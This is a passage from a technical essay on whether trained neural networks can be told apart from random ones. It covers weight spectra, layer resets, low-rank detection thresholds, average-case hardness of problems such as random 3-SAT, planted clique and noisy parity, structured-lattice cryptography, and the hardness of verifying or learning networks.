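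They tested this on classifiers with seven hidden layers, trained to sort small colour photographs into ten categories. They estimated the covariances from a single trained network and used them to redraw the weights of every hidden layer at random. At the largest width, the trained network classified 92% of new images correctly. The redrawn network classified 85% correctly, or 89% after they retrained only its final layer. The gap was wider in narrower networks.

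Accuracy alone is weak evidence, because some methods with no learned features also do well on these photographs. Most such methods that resemble this architecture stay below 83%, but Guth and colleagues cite one that reaches 90%. A better check is to divide the covariance out of the trained weights and see whether noise remains. Guth and colleagues averaged the covariances of 50 trained networks and computed $G=WC^{-1/2}$ for each network. The share of resulting eigenvalues outside the Marchenko-Pastur range was 2% in the second layer, 4% in the fourth and 8% in the sixth, down from more than 25% in the sixth layer before this step.

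The learned part of the covariance was small. In a shallower network with layers 128 neurons wide, about 30 directions contained everything that mattered for accuracy. Networks trained from different starting weights agreed on those directions after rotation. The rest of the spectrum followed the Marchenko-Pastur curve.

Guth and colleagues also followed a layer of 512 neurons through training. For each principal direction of the final covariance, they listed the 512 neurons' weights along it and compared the list with its starting values. The lists grew longer, beginning with the strongest directions, but hardly turned: their cosine similarity to the starting lists stayed fairly close to 1, whereas two unrelated lists of that length would typically have a cosine of about 0.04. A neuron that began with twice the typical weight along some direction therefore ended with roughly twice the typical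 weight. In symbols,

$$W(t)\approx W(0)\,C(t)^{1/2},$$

so anyone who knows the final covariance can nearly recover the original random numbers.

How well the Gaussian model fits depends on the architecture. These classifiers use fixed filters called wavelets to detect edges and textures, and learn only how to combine the filters' outputs. Ordinary convolutional networks learn their own filters, which respond to particular orientations and scales, and a single normal distribution can't produce such filters. Even with fixed filters, the Gaussian version failed on the larger ImageNet dataset at practical widths. The Gaussian model also gives individual neurons no special role, since any rotation of a layer would work equally well. The readable neurons in language models are therefore evidence that these models are not Gaussian rainbow networks.

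### Resetting one layer at a time

In a more direct experiment, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019, *Are All Layers Created Equal?*) put noise back into a trained network. They either reset a layer to its starting weights or replaced its weights with a fresh random draw from the same distribution. They left the other layers as trained and did no retraining.

In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) repeated the experiment on 100 six-layer digit-reading networks. The trained networks averaged 96.8% accuracy.

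| Layer | Points of accuracy lost after a reset | Same answer as before the reset | Points lost after re-randomizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.9 | 57% | 86.9 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 92% | 86.7 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 96% | 86.6 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 97% | 87.4 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 96% | 87.0 |
| 6 | 7.0 | 91% | 86.8 |

Returning layers 3 to 5 to their initial random weights barely affected the networks' performance. But replacing any layer's weights with new random ones reduced accuracy to chance, even though the new weights were statistically indistinguishable from the initial ones. The other layers had adapted to the specific random weights that layer started with, as they did in the network with frozen layers described in the section on spectra.

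This seems to conflict with the rainbow experiments, in which fresh noise worked well. The rotation probably explains the difference, because re-randomizing a layer changes its outputs without adjusting the next layer to fit. In a wide enough network, redrawing the weights of layers 3 to 5 and then applying the right rotation might do little harm, though neither group tried this.

Zhang and colleagues found that how far a layer's weights moved during training did not predict whether the network would still work after that layer was reset. Wider networks tolerated resets better, and networks trained on harder images tolerated them worse. Layers that could be reset individually usually could not be reset together. In a digit-reading network, resetting all the layers above the first at once ruined the predictions, but resetting alternate layers left them mostly intact.

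In residual networks, or ResNets, by contrast, most blocks survived both resetting and re-randomizing. Each block adds its output to its input, so the input also passes through unchanged. In a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet, resetting one block raised the error rate from 31.7% to 32.4% on average. In a 50-layer ResNet, it rose from 34.7% to 38.5%.

If a block adds little to a signal that bypasses it anyway, replacing the block is close to deleting it, so this tolerance doesn't show that the trained blocks were noise. To find out whether random blocks do anything useful, Zhang and colleagues trained ResNets with many blocks frozen at their starting values, and others without those blocks. On small colour photographs, the 152-layer network had an error rate of 9.2% either way. On ImageNet, the random blocks lowered its error rate from 41.5% to 35.8%, but they raised the 50-layer network's error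 rate from 41.5% to 44.4%.

Transformers also have connections that bypass layers. When Mason-Williams and colleagues re-randomized single layers of GPT-2 and GPT-2 Large, performance often barely changed. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) replaced one MLP layer of a 12-layer GPT-2 with fresh random weights. The damage was severe in the first block and much milder in the others. The paper notes that fresh weights are usually small, so the new layer disturbs the signal only a little.

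Other kinds of randomization do far more harm. *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* (2026) grouped a matrix's weights into clusters that each share one value, then replaced those values with random ones. In an early layer of a compressed Llama model, perplexity was 102.6 when the new values kept the original order from smallest to largest, and in the tens of thousands when they didn't. Breaking the order in a late layer of SmolLM2 raised perplexity to 665,943. One plausible reason for the contrast with GPT-2 is that all the weights in a cluster receive the same wrong value, so their errors can add up instead of cancelling.

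### Traces of the starting weights

Weight decay can remove almost all of the initial random values from a network's weights during training (see the section on rank), but the random start may still have a detectable effect. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) trained small Qwen-style models on about 10 billion tokens and compared each model's internal activations with those of its untrained version. Every pair matched at a significance level of 0.01, and different random seeds produced distinct activation patterns.

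*Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) looked for such traces in the text that models write. It trained language models from different starting weights on the same data in the same order, then trained classifiers to tell which model had written a passage. The influence of the starting weights was strong early in training and faded gradually between 10 billion and 1 trillion tokens. This result is compatible with the activation fingerprints, because those come from models with about as much training as the earliest of these checkpoints, and because activations can differ in ways that hardly affect the text. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) describes earlier work with similarly mixed results, in which repeated training runs of the Pythia models mostly developed alike but a few seeds produced outliers.

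The starting weights influence which neuron learns which feature, and that arbitrary assignment can persist after weight decay has erased the starting values. A trace of the seed in the trained weights may therefore reflect this assignment rather than leftover noise. This kind of randomness is harmless to someone studying the network, because reordering the neurons doesn't change what it computes.

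### Spectra of layers that matter and layers that don't

A good measure of learned structure might be expected to distinguish the layers a trained network needs from those it could do without. Mason-Williams and colleagues tested the tail exponent $\alpha$, which its proponents expect to lie between 2 and 6 in well-trained layers. All six layers of the digit-reading networks had average exponents between 3.8 and 4.8. After a layer's weights were reset or redrawn at random, the exponents varied widely and were mostly far above 6, whether or not accuracy survived. Some networks whose accuracy had fallen to chance still had an exponent of about 5 in the randomized layer.

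A reset layer is untrained, so an exponent outside the expected range describes it correctly, but the exponent does not show whether the network needs the layer. Mason-Williams and colleagues tested the link to performance more directly by fixing each layer's singular values throughout training and letting only the directions change. Networks with exponents of 2 to 6, 10 to 12, and 18 to 20 all reached about 90% accuracy. This is well below the 96.8% from ordinary training, and recognizing digits is an easy task, but it shows that a network can learn a good deal while its spectrum stays fixed.

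### How strong a pattern must be to show

Even when training does change the spectrum, a learned pattern has to reach a certain strength before it produces an outlier. Suppose a large square matrix is

$$W=X+s\,uv^\top,$$

where $X$ is noise with singular values between 0 and 2, and $u$ and $v$ are directions of length 1, unrelated to the noise. The added pattern has rank 1 and strength $s$. It responds to inputs along $v$ by producing an output along $u$.

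Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved where the singular values of such a matrix end up as it grows. For a square matrix, an outlier at $z$ has to satisfy

$$\int\frac{z}{z^2-t^2}\,d\mu(t)=\frac1s,$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of the noise's singular values. For the quarter-circle distribution, the left side works out to $(z-\sqrt{z^2-4})/2$. This equals 1 at the edge of the bulk, $z=2$, and falls towards zero as $z$ grows. If $s$ is 1 or less, the right side is at least 1, so there is no solution beyond the edge and no outlier. If $s$ is greater than 1, the solution is

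$$z=s+\frac1s,$$

and the squared overlap between the outlier's singular vector and the true direction is $1-1/s^2$.

| Strength $s$ | Largest singular value | Squared overlap with the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2.01 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.89 |

At $s=2$, the outlier is well separated from the bulk, but its direction differs from the pattern's by 30 degrees. The sign pattern in the section on spectra had a strength of about 2.9, which is why its outlier appeared at 3.2. The threshold is different for matrices that are not square. For BERT's up-projections, where the noise singular values lie between 1/2 and 3/2, it is 0.71.

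A pattern below the threshold can still have a large effect on the layer's output. For example, if $s=0.9$ and an input of length 1 lies along $v$, the noise produces an output of length about 1 and the pattern adds an output of length 0.9 in an unrelated direction, so the pattern supplies 45% of the squared length of the output. The pattern isn't visible in the spectrum, so if the network's typical inputs lie along $v$, much of what the layer does can't be seen in its singular values.

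Someone who knows $v$ can find the pattern easily. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, noise turns almost every fixed input of length 1 into an output whose length is within a few hundredths of 1, while the input $v$ gives an output of length 1.35. The activations can suggest which directions to try. A search for singular vectors that match the activations, like the one Staats and colleagues did, would still miss this pattern, because below the threshold no singular vector points along $v$.

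The same limit applies to how rainbow networks learn. Their training amplifies existing noise instead of adding an unrelated pattern, and an outlier appears only when the amplification along a direction exceeds √2. Training could therefore strengthen a direction by 40% without producing an outlier.

Patterns are harder to separate from the noise when there are many of them. *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers* (2025) studied matrices in which a fixed fraction of all directions contain patterns of equal strength. These patterns must be stronger than a single pattern would need to be before their singular values form a group separate from the bulk. For small fractions, the extra strength needed grows roughly as the cube root of the fraction, so it rises steeply at first. Weaker patterns can change the shape of the bulk without splitting it, and a curve fitted to the bulk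 with an adjustable variance might hide part of that change.

Finding an outlier therefore doesn't guarantee that every pattern has been found. For example, a large matrix with one pattern of strength 2 and ten unrelated patterns of strength 0.9 has a single outlier. A researcher who kept the outlier and discarded the rest as noise would lose ten of the eleven patterns, which account for two-thirds of the combined squared norm of all eleven.

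### A perfect copy of a random network

Better sensitivity would reveal weak patterns, but Thamm and colleagues describe a case with no pattern to find. In this case, mentioned in the section on spectra, one network (the student) learns to imitate a random network (the teacher) perfectly. The student has the same shape as the teacher but different starting weights. A perfect student can end up with the teacher's random weights, apart from the order of its neurons.

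A network that passes every test for randomness may thus contain no leftover noise at all.

Subtracting the starting weights doesn't help with the perfect student either, because its final and starting weights are independent random matrices. Their difference is just more noise, with its edge at 2√2 instead of 2. Subtraction did help with the lazily trained network in the section on spectra, where Thamm and colleagues argue that the learned change was too small beside the noise. That network's second hidden layer also contributed little, since resetting it lowered accuracy only from 50.4% to 42.3%.

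These statistics can't detect that the student is a copy of the teacher, but other tests would. Re-randomizing one of the student's layers would ruin its imitation of the teacher, and comparing the two networks' weights would reveal the copying. The information is in the match between the networks, which no test of the student's weights alone can measure.

Real training data is rarely this unhelpful. In the image classifiers that Thamm and colleagues studied, a few strong directions captured the learned rule. A perfect student may also be hard to produce, given Daniely and Vardi's theorems on the difficulty of learning random networks from examples.

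## Random hard problems and what structure does to them

The pessimistic argument about trained networks starts from the belief that some problems are hard on random instances. Nobody has proved this for any of the problems below, and a proof would show that P ≠ NP. The evidence is that decades of attempts to find efficient algorithms have failed, and that particular families of algorithms have been proved to fail. Small changes in how the instances are drawn can make the same problems easy.

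### Refuting random 3-SAT formulas

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses about true-or-false variables. The clause $(x_1\lor x_2\lor\neg x_3)$, for example, holds if $x_1$ is true, $x_2$ is true, or $x_3$ is false, so it fails for only one of the eight settings of its variables. To draw a random formula, a program picks three variables at random for each clause and negates each with probability 1/2.

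Any fixed assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses has on average

$$2^n\left(\tfrac78\right)^m$$

satisfying assignments. For 100 variables and 1,000 clauses, this is about $10^{-28}$, so practically every such formula is unsatisfiable. The hard part is proving it for a particular formula. A refutation algorithm may give up on some formulas, but it must never call a satisfiable one unsatisfiable. Answering "unsatisfiable" every time would almost always be correct, but it wouldn't count as refutation. Someone who wants to prove that no input makes a network produce a harmful output has a similar task.

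A formula that contains all eight sign patterns on the same three variables has a short refutation, because every assignment violates one of those clauses. In a large random formula with ten clauses per variable, the clauses almost never overlap this much, and any contradiction involves a large part of the formula. Chvátal and Szemerédi proved in 1988 that resolution, the proof method behind most practical solvers, needs exponentially long proofs for such formulas. The known polynomial-time methods for refuting random formulas with $n$ variables need roughly $n^{1.5}$ clauses. For 10,000 variables, that is about a million clauses (ignoring constant factors), although nearly all random formulas with more than about 43,000 clauses are unsatisfiable.

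A related belief, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, held that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI disproved it in October 2026 with an algorithm that counts a formula's satisfying assignments in subexponential time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. A count of zero proves that a formula is unsatisfiable, so the algorithm can refute random formulas too. But Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* points out that subexponential is not polynomial, and the belief that no polynomial-time algorithm refutes most random formulas still stands.

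### Finding a planted clique

A clique is a set of vertices in a graph that are all joined to one another. In a graph of who knows whom, for example, three people who all know each other form a clique of three. In a random graph, a coin flip decides whether each pair of vertices is joined. A random graph on 10,000 vertices has on average about 26,000 cliques of 20 vertices, 12 of 21 and 0.003 of 22, so its largest cliques have about 20 vertices.

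To plant a clique, someone picks $k$ vertices at random and joins every pair of them. The problem is to find these vertices. A planted clique of 30 is almost certainly the largest in the graph, so an exhaustive search would find it, but there are about $4\times10^{61}$ sets of 20 vertices to check. The search time grows roughly like $n^{c\log n}$ for some constant $c$. This is called quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

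Known efficient methods can find a planted clique only if its size is at least of order $\sqrt n$, which is 100 here. Each vertex of the random graph has about 5,000 neighbours, with a standard deviation of 50. A planted clique of 30 gives each of its vertices about 15 extra neighbours, which is too few to notice, while a clique of 100 gives each about 50.

Searching for the clique with singular values has much the same limit. If we write the graph as a matrix with +1 for each joined pair and −1 for the others, the clique adds a pattern of strength $k$ to noise whose singular values reach about 200. By the threshold in the previous section, the pattern creates an outlying singular value only when $k$ exceeds 100. Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov turned this idea into an algorithm in 1998. Guessing a few members of the clique and searching only among their common neighbours lowers the required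 clique size by a constant factor, but each guess multiplies the running time by about $n$.

No polynomial-time method is known for finding much smaller planted cliques. Researchers have proved that several broad families of algorithms fail at this task. One is sum-of-squares, which searches for algebraic proofs and includes many of the best methods for problems of this kind. A method outside these families could still succeed.

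### Learning parity with noise

Suppose someone has a secret list of bits $s=(s_1,\dots,s_n)$. They repeatedly choose a random subset of positions and announce whether the secret bits there add up to an even number (0) or an odd number (1). Take $n=3$ and three announcements:

$$s_1+s_2=1,\qquad s_2+s_3=1,\qquad s_1+s_2+s_3=0\pmod 2.$$

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives $s_3=1$, and then $s_2=0$ and $s_1=1$. This is Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations. It takes roughly $n^3$ steps, and slightly more than $n$ random equations are usually enough to find the solution.

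Now suppose that some of the announcements are wrong. If the second one is flipped to 0, elimination gives (0, 1, 1), which has two wrong bits out of three. The damage gets worse with size, because adding equations also adds their errors. If each answer is wrong with probability $\eta$, the sum of $t$ equations is right with probability

$$\frac{1+(1-2\eta)^t}{2}.$$

With 100 unknowns, isolating one bit requires combining about 50 equations. If 10% of the answers are wrong, the result is right 50.0007% of the time, hardly better than a coin flip.

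A solver can instead pick 100 equations and hope they are all correct. They will be about once in 38,000 tries, so a problem with 100 unknowns is easy for a computer. With 1,000 unknowns, it takes about $6\times10^{45}$ tries. The best known general algorithm for constant noise, due to Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, takes about $2^{cn/\log n}$ steps for some constant $c$ and needs a similar number of equations. Cryptographers have relied on the problem for decades. Anyone can add a random list of bits to an unknown secret and correct the answers to match, so an algorithm that works for most secrets can be made to work for all of them.

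### Hardness belongs to a distribution

Each of these beliefs applies only to instances drawn from one particular distribution. Instances drawn from another may or may not be easier, as three ways of hiding an assignment in a random 3-SAT formula show. In each case, the formula has ten clauses per variable and many thousands of variables.

The obvious way to plant a solution in a random 3-SAT formula is to choose an assignment and keep only random clauses that it satisfies. Seven of the eight sign patterns survive, and a given variable's sign agrees with the hidden assignment in four of them, so the signs give information about the assignment. Each variable appears in about 30 clauses, and a majority vote over its signs recovers almost 80% of the hidden values. If there are enough clauses per variable, standard repair methods can find the rest.

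A more careful way to hide the assignment is to keep only clauses in which an odd number of signs agree with it. Each sign then agrees exactly half the time, so neither a majority vote nor any test on pairs of variables reveals anything. But each clause now gives a linear equation modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination finds the assignment almost immediately.

If we then break the odd-number rule in a random 10% of the clauses, elimination fails too. The hidden assignment still satisfies about 97.5% of the clauses, compared with the 87.5% expected of an arbitrary assignment, but no known polynomial-time method finds it. All three distributions are non-random by construction, but only the first two are known to be easy.

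### When an algorithm can use the structure

The parity problems also show that the usual evidence of hardness can be misleading. A random system with three variables in each equation and ten times as many equations as variables almost certainly has no solution. Elimination proves this quickly, but sum-of-squares provably needs exponential time to do so. The standard proof that sum-of-squares fails on random 3-SAT is derived from this result, so part of the evidence that random 3-SAT is hard comes from an easy problem. This doesn't make random 3-SAT itself easy, since nobody has found a way to apply elimination to it.

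Lattice reduction has produced similar surprises. A lattice is the set of points you can reach by adding whole-number multiples of some given vectors. Lattice reduction repeatedly replaces these vectors with shorter combinations of them. The standard version, LLL, published by Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász in 1982, runs in polynomial time. Finding the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice is hard, but in $n$ dimensions LLL always finds one at most about $2^{n/2}$ times as long.

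This guarantee is weak, but it is enough when the hidden answer is extremely short compared with everything else. Suppose someone publishes 50 random numbers $a_1,\dots,a_{50}$ and the total

$$b=\sum_i s_i a_i,$$

where every $s_i$ is a secret +1 or −1. There are about $10^{15}$ ways to choose the signs. A solver can build a lattice in which each point corresponds to a whole-number combination of the $a_i$ and $b$, and a point is short only if the multipliers are small and the combination is almost exactly zero. The secret signs give such a point. If the numbers have about 1,250 bits each, nearly every other combination is so much longer that LLL has to find the right one. An error in the twentieth decimal place destroys this guarantee.

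Zadik, Song and colleagues applied the same idea to a clustering problem in 2021. The points in $d$ dimensions look like ordinary Gaussian noise, except that each point's coordinate along one hidden direction is exactly +1 or −1. LLL finds this direction with barely more than $d$ points, although results about sum-of-squares and similar methods had suggested that finding it efficiently would take far more. As with the sign problem, a little noise in these coordinates makes the problem hard for LLL.

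### The overlap gap property

The arrangement of a problem's solutions can also be evidence that the problem is hard. A problem has the overlap gap property if any two of its solutions are either close together or far apart. In a more general version, no $m$ solutions can all be at intermediate distances from one another.

This gap rules out any stable algorithm, meaning one whose output changes only a little when its input changes a little. Suppose a stable algorithm solves a random instance, and someone gradually changes that instance into an unrelated one. The output has to move in small steps from one solution to a distant one, so at some point it would be at an intermediate distance from where it started. The gap makes that impossible, provided it holds along the whole path. Many of the best algorithms for random problems are stable, so researchers often treat the gap as a sign of hardness.

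In *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?*, Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to a very simple neural network with a single layer of $N$ weights, each +1 or −1. The network labels each of $P$ random data points +1 or −1. To label a point $a$, it computes the weighted sum $a\cdot x$, where $x$ is the vector of weights, and applies a square wave that switches between +1 and −1 each time the sum grows by $\delta$. A collision is two different weight settings that produce the same labels on all $P$ points. Cryptographers want functions whose collisions exist but are infeasible to find.

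When $\delta$ is very small, the labels behave like coin flips. Two unrelated weight settings then agree on all $P$ points with probability $2^{-P}$. There are about $2^{2N}$ pairs of settings, so such collisions exist as long as $P$ is below about $2N$. Benedetti and colleagues calculated that, for groups of $m$ collisions between unrelated settings, the overlap gap appears at

$$\frac PN=\frac{2\ln2}{\ln(1+m)}.$$

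With $m=5$, this is about 0.77. So between $0.77N$ and $2N$ data points, exponentially many collisions exist, but no stable algorithm can find them. Larger groups extend this range to even fewer data points.

Starting from a random weight setting and flipping a few weights almost never finds a collision when the number of data points is proportional to $N$. A message-passing algorithm, which repeatedly updates an estimate of each weight, did better. With $\delta=0.6$ it found collisions up to about $0.15N$ data points, far below the point where the calculation predicts failure, which is about $0.9N$, where the overlap gap for $m=5$ begins. Perhaps larger groups would show a gap with fewer data points, or a better algorithm exists for the range in between.

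The gap doesn't rule out unstable algorithms. Benedetti and colleagues note that Gaussian elimination can solve linear problems even when their solutions are disconnected. Elimination is unstable because changing one equation can flip about half the bits in the answer. LLL is similarly sensitive to its input. Their conjecture that nobody can find these collisions efficiently therefore depends on the square wave leaving no algebraic structure that such a method could use.

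In this study, the data are random and a solver is free to choose the weights. The study therefore provides a candidate hard problem about neural networks, but it doesn't show that a trained network's weights are hard to analyse.

### Structured lattices in deployed cryptography

Cryptographers deliberately build structured instances that they want to stay hard. ML-KEM, a US standard for agreeing on encryption keys, is designed to resist quantum computers. Each public key contains a random-looking matrix $A$ and the list

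$$t=As+e\pmod{3329},$$

where $s$ and $e$ are secret lists of small numbers. This is the parity problem again, with a larger modulus and small errors instead of flipped bits. Every key is a planted instance, since its owner chose the secret first and computed $t$ from it. ML-KEM's security requires that nobody can tell $t$ from a random list, although it is nothing of the kind.

The matrix $A$ is structured too. It consists of square blocks in which one column determines all the others. A 4 by 4 block made from the numbers 2, 7, 1 and 8 would be

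$$\begin{pmatrix}2&-8&-1&-7\\7&2&-8&-1\\1&7&2&-8\\8&1&7&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each column is the previous one shifted down one place, with the bottom number moved to the top and its sign changed. ML-KEM's blocks are 256 by 256, so 256 numbers determine all 65,536 entries. Any sensible comparison with a shuffled block would detect this immediately. But Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the structure makes the schemes more efficient, and that the most practical attacks essentially ignore it. Most web servers and browsers support ML-KEM, and Signal and iMessage use it. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* reported in October 2025 that post-quantum encryption protected most of the human traffic Cloudflare handled.

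In November 2026, Anthropic published an attack that does use the structure. An internal Claude model had found a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, gives the running time in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) as approximately

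$$n^{\,\mathrm{poly}(k)\log n},$$

where $n$ is the size of each block, $k$ is related to the number of blocks, and $\mathrm{poly}(k)$ is some polynomial in $k$. Cryptographers had expected the cost of breaking these lattices to grow much faster with $n$. So the structure makes the problem far easier once the blocks are large enough.

The factor in the exponent matters a great deal at practical sizes. With $n=256$, the plain expression $n^{\log_2n}$ is $2^{64}$, which is within reach of a large computing effort. If the exponent is 16 times as large, it becomes $2^{1024}$. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations even against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and of ML-DSA, a related standard for digital signatures. The older attacks need vastly fewer operations and are already out of reach. The new algorithm's advantage appears as $n$ grows, but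 both standards reach their higher security levels by raising $k$ and keeping $n$ at 256.

CIRG therefore concludes that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, though it expects improvements in the near future. The US standards agency NIST reviewed the research and reaffirmed its confidence in the standards, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic became less confident about structured lattices in the long term and more confident about unstructured ones. Anthropic had found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and its other papers strengthened the theory behind them.

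Structure can also help an attacker by a large but limited amount. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a July attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. The attack uses a symmetry of HAWK's lattice, meaning a way to rearrange the lattice that leaves it unchanged. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the estimated number of operations needed to break the HAWK-512 version fell from $2^{150}$ to $2^{108}$. That is about four trillion times fewer, but the attack is still impractical, and the number of operations still grows exponentially with key size.

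### Usable structure

Whether structure helps also depends on the question. A function that Miklós Ajtai proposed in 1996 turns a list $x$ of zeros and ones into $Ax \pmod q$, where $A$ is a random matrix. Take the very small case $A=(3,5,6)$ and $q=7$. Two inputs collide when their difference $z$ satisfies

$$3z_1+5z_2+6z_3=0\pmod 7$$

and every entry of $z$ is −1, 0 or 1. Elimination easily finds solutions of the equation, such as (1, 5, 0), but this one is useless because of the 5. The solution (1, 1, 1) does give a collision, between the inputs (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0).

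In three dimensions, trial and error is enough to find the small solution. In hundreds of dimensions, the best known algorithms take exponential time for suitable choices of $q$ and the size of $A$, even on a quantum computer. The evidence that no efficient algorithm exists is unusually strong, because one that worked on random matrices $A$ would also solve certain lattice problems in the worst case. Because the equation is linear and completely public, elimination can find some solution, but no known method can find a small one efficiently.

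Structure therefore makes a problem easier when an algorithm can use it to answer the question. To show that a particular question about a trained network is easy, someone has to find a method that uses the network's structure to answer it.

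## Whether trained networks are easier to analyse than random ones

Whether training makes a network easier to analyse depends on what someone wants to know and whether they have the weights. Most random networks are hard to learn from examples of their behaviour. But if a random network is wide and not too deep, reading its weights can give a better estimate of its average output than running it, for the same amount of computation. Nobody has a comparable general method for trained networks.

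### Learning a network from examples

Daniely and Vardi proved their result for very simple networks, with $n$ inputs and roughly $\log^2 n$ hidden ReLU neurons whose incoming weights are random. The network adds up the neurons' outputs and clips the total to between 0 and 1. An adversary sees the weights and picks a distribution of inputs. The learner sees only inputs from that distribution and the network's outputs on them, and has to find a predictor with mean squared error at most 0.1. The predictor can be any program, not just a neural network.

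No polynomial-time learner can do this for most weights if random K-SAT formulas, which have $K$ variables per clause, are hard to refute. The exact assumption is that for every $d$, there is some $K$ for which no efficient algorithm refutes random formulas with $n^d$ clauses.

The learner never sees the weights, so the theorem is relevant to copying a model through its public interface but has little bearing on inspecting the weights.

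It does have a corollary about structure, though. If at least 90% of random weight matrices have some property, then networks with that property must also be hard to learn, since a learner that could learn all of them could learn most random networks. Any property that makes learning easy must therefore be rare among random matrices. Trained weights have many rare properties, and some of these may make learning easier. Correlations among the weights are not enough by themselves to do so, as the first section explained.

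### Checking every input

In exact verification, the verifier has the network's weights. It must either find an input in a given range that makes the output exceed some threshold or prove that no such input exists.

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard in the worst case. Soltanalian (2026) proved in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that adding a little random noise to the weights does not, in general, make it easy. Noise would have made it easy if the worst cases depended on delicate coincidences among the weights, because it would have destroyed those coincidences.

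The proof turns a 3-SAT formula into a network. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and each clause becomes four ReLU neurons. For the clause $(x_1\lor x_2\lor\neg x_3)$, write $a=x_1$, $b=x_2$ and $c=1-x_3$. The clause adds this to the network's output:

$$\tfrac23\Big[\mathrm{ReLU}(a-\tfrac12)+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-\tfrac12)+\mathrm{ReLU}(c-\tfrac12)\Big]-\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\tfrac{a+b+c}{3}-\tfrac13\Big).$$

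If two of the three terms are true, the bracket contributes 2/3 and the last neuron subtracts 1/3, which leaves 1/3. One or three true terms also give 1/3, and none gives 0. The output is therefore a third of the number of satisfied clauses. Soltanalian proved that inputs strictly between 0 and 1 never give a higher output than the true-or-false assignment they round to, so with $m$ clauses the output can reach $m/3$ only if the formula is satisfiable.

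To make this hold under noise, the proof uses Johan Håstad's theorem that it is NP-hard even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least 10% of the clauses. The largest output is $m/3$ in the satisfiable case and at most $0.3m$ in the other case, so a threshold halfway between them has a margin of $m/60$, or about $0.017m$, on each side.

Soltanalian then added normal noise with a standard deviation of $2^{-11}$, about 0.0005, to every weight and bias, all of which originally lie between −1 and 1. On average, this noise shifts the output by at most about $0.009m$, whatever the input, and the correct answer changes with probability at most $e^{-m/8}$. A verifier that was always right, and fast on average over the noise for every starting network, would therefore give an efficient randomized algorithm for every problem in NP.

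The argument works because the margin grows as fast as the number of noisy weights. If an unsatisfiable formula could come within one clause of being satisfied, the margin would stay fixed while the total effect of the noise grew. In numerical tests of that case, the noise the proof could tolerate fell by a factor of about 136 as the network grew 128 times larger.

These networks are far from random and sparse, with at most three inputs to each hidden neuron, so networks with structured, sparse weights can still be hard to verify. But each one was deliberately constructed from a hard formula. Soltanalian makes no prediction about networks trained on real data, and says that fast algorithms remain possible when training leaves wide margins or when few neurons are "unstable".

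### Sparse and low-rank networks

A ReLU neuron is stable if its input keeps the same sign over the whole range being checked. The verifier can then treat it as a linear function. An unstable neuron may be on or off, so the verifier has to consider both cases, and $k$ unstable neurons require up to $2^k$ cases.

Sparsity can make neurons stable. Suppose each of a neuron's inputs can move by 0.1 in either direction, each nonzero weight has size 0.1, and the weighted sum is 0.5 when every input is at the middle of its range. With 100 nonzero weights, the sum can move by 1 and may change sign. With 10, it can move by only 0.1, so it stays positive and the neuron is stable.

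In 2018, Kai Xiao and colleagues trained image classifiers to be easier to verify. Making the weights sparser turned some intractable verification problems into tractable ones, and training for stability as well made verification another 4 to 13 times faster. They chose their training method to produce these properties, so the result shows that the properties can make networks easier to verify, but not that ordinary training produces them.

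Low rank could also make analysis easier, because if a network's first weight matrix has exact rank $r$, the output depends on only $r$ combinations of the inputs, however many inputs there are. With one hidden layer, the output is linear except at the boundaries where neurons switch on or off, so its maximum lies at a point where these boundaries cross one another or the edges of the input range. Soltanalian found the exact maxima of networks with 32 hidden neurons and three inputs by checking 8,436 combinations of boundaries and edges.

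The number of crossings grows very fast with $r$. When $r=10$, the boundaries of 1,000 neurons can cross at about $2.6\times10^{23}$ points. Trained matrices also nearly always have full rank, so a verifier would first have to discard the smaller singular values and then prove that the discarded part never matters. Proving this is also the main obstacle in the work on trained transformers described below.

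### Estimating the average output

Random weights make a network's average output easier to estimate. The standard method, sampling, runs the network on $N$ random inputs and averages the results. Its squared error falls in proportion to $1/N$, whatever the weights are. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes ARC's cumulant propagation method, which does better than sampling on wide random networks.

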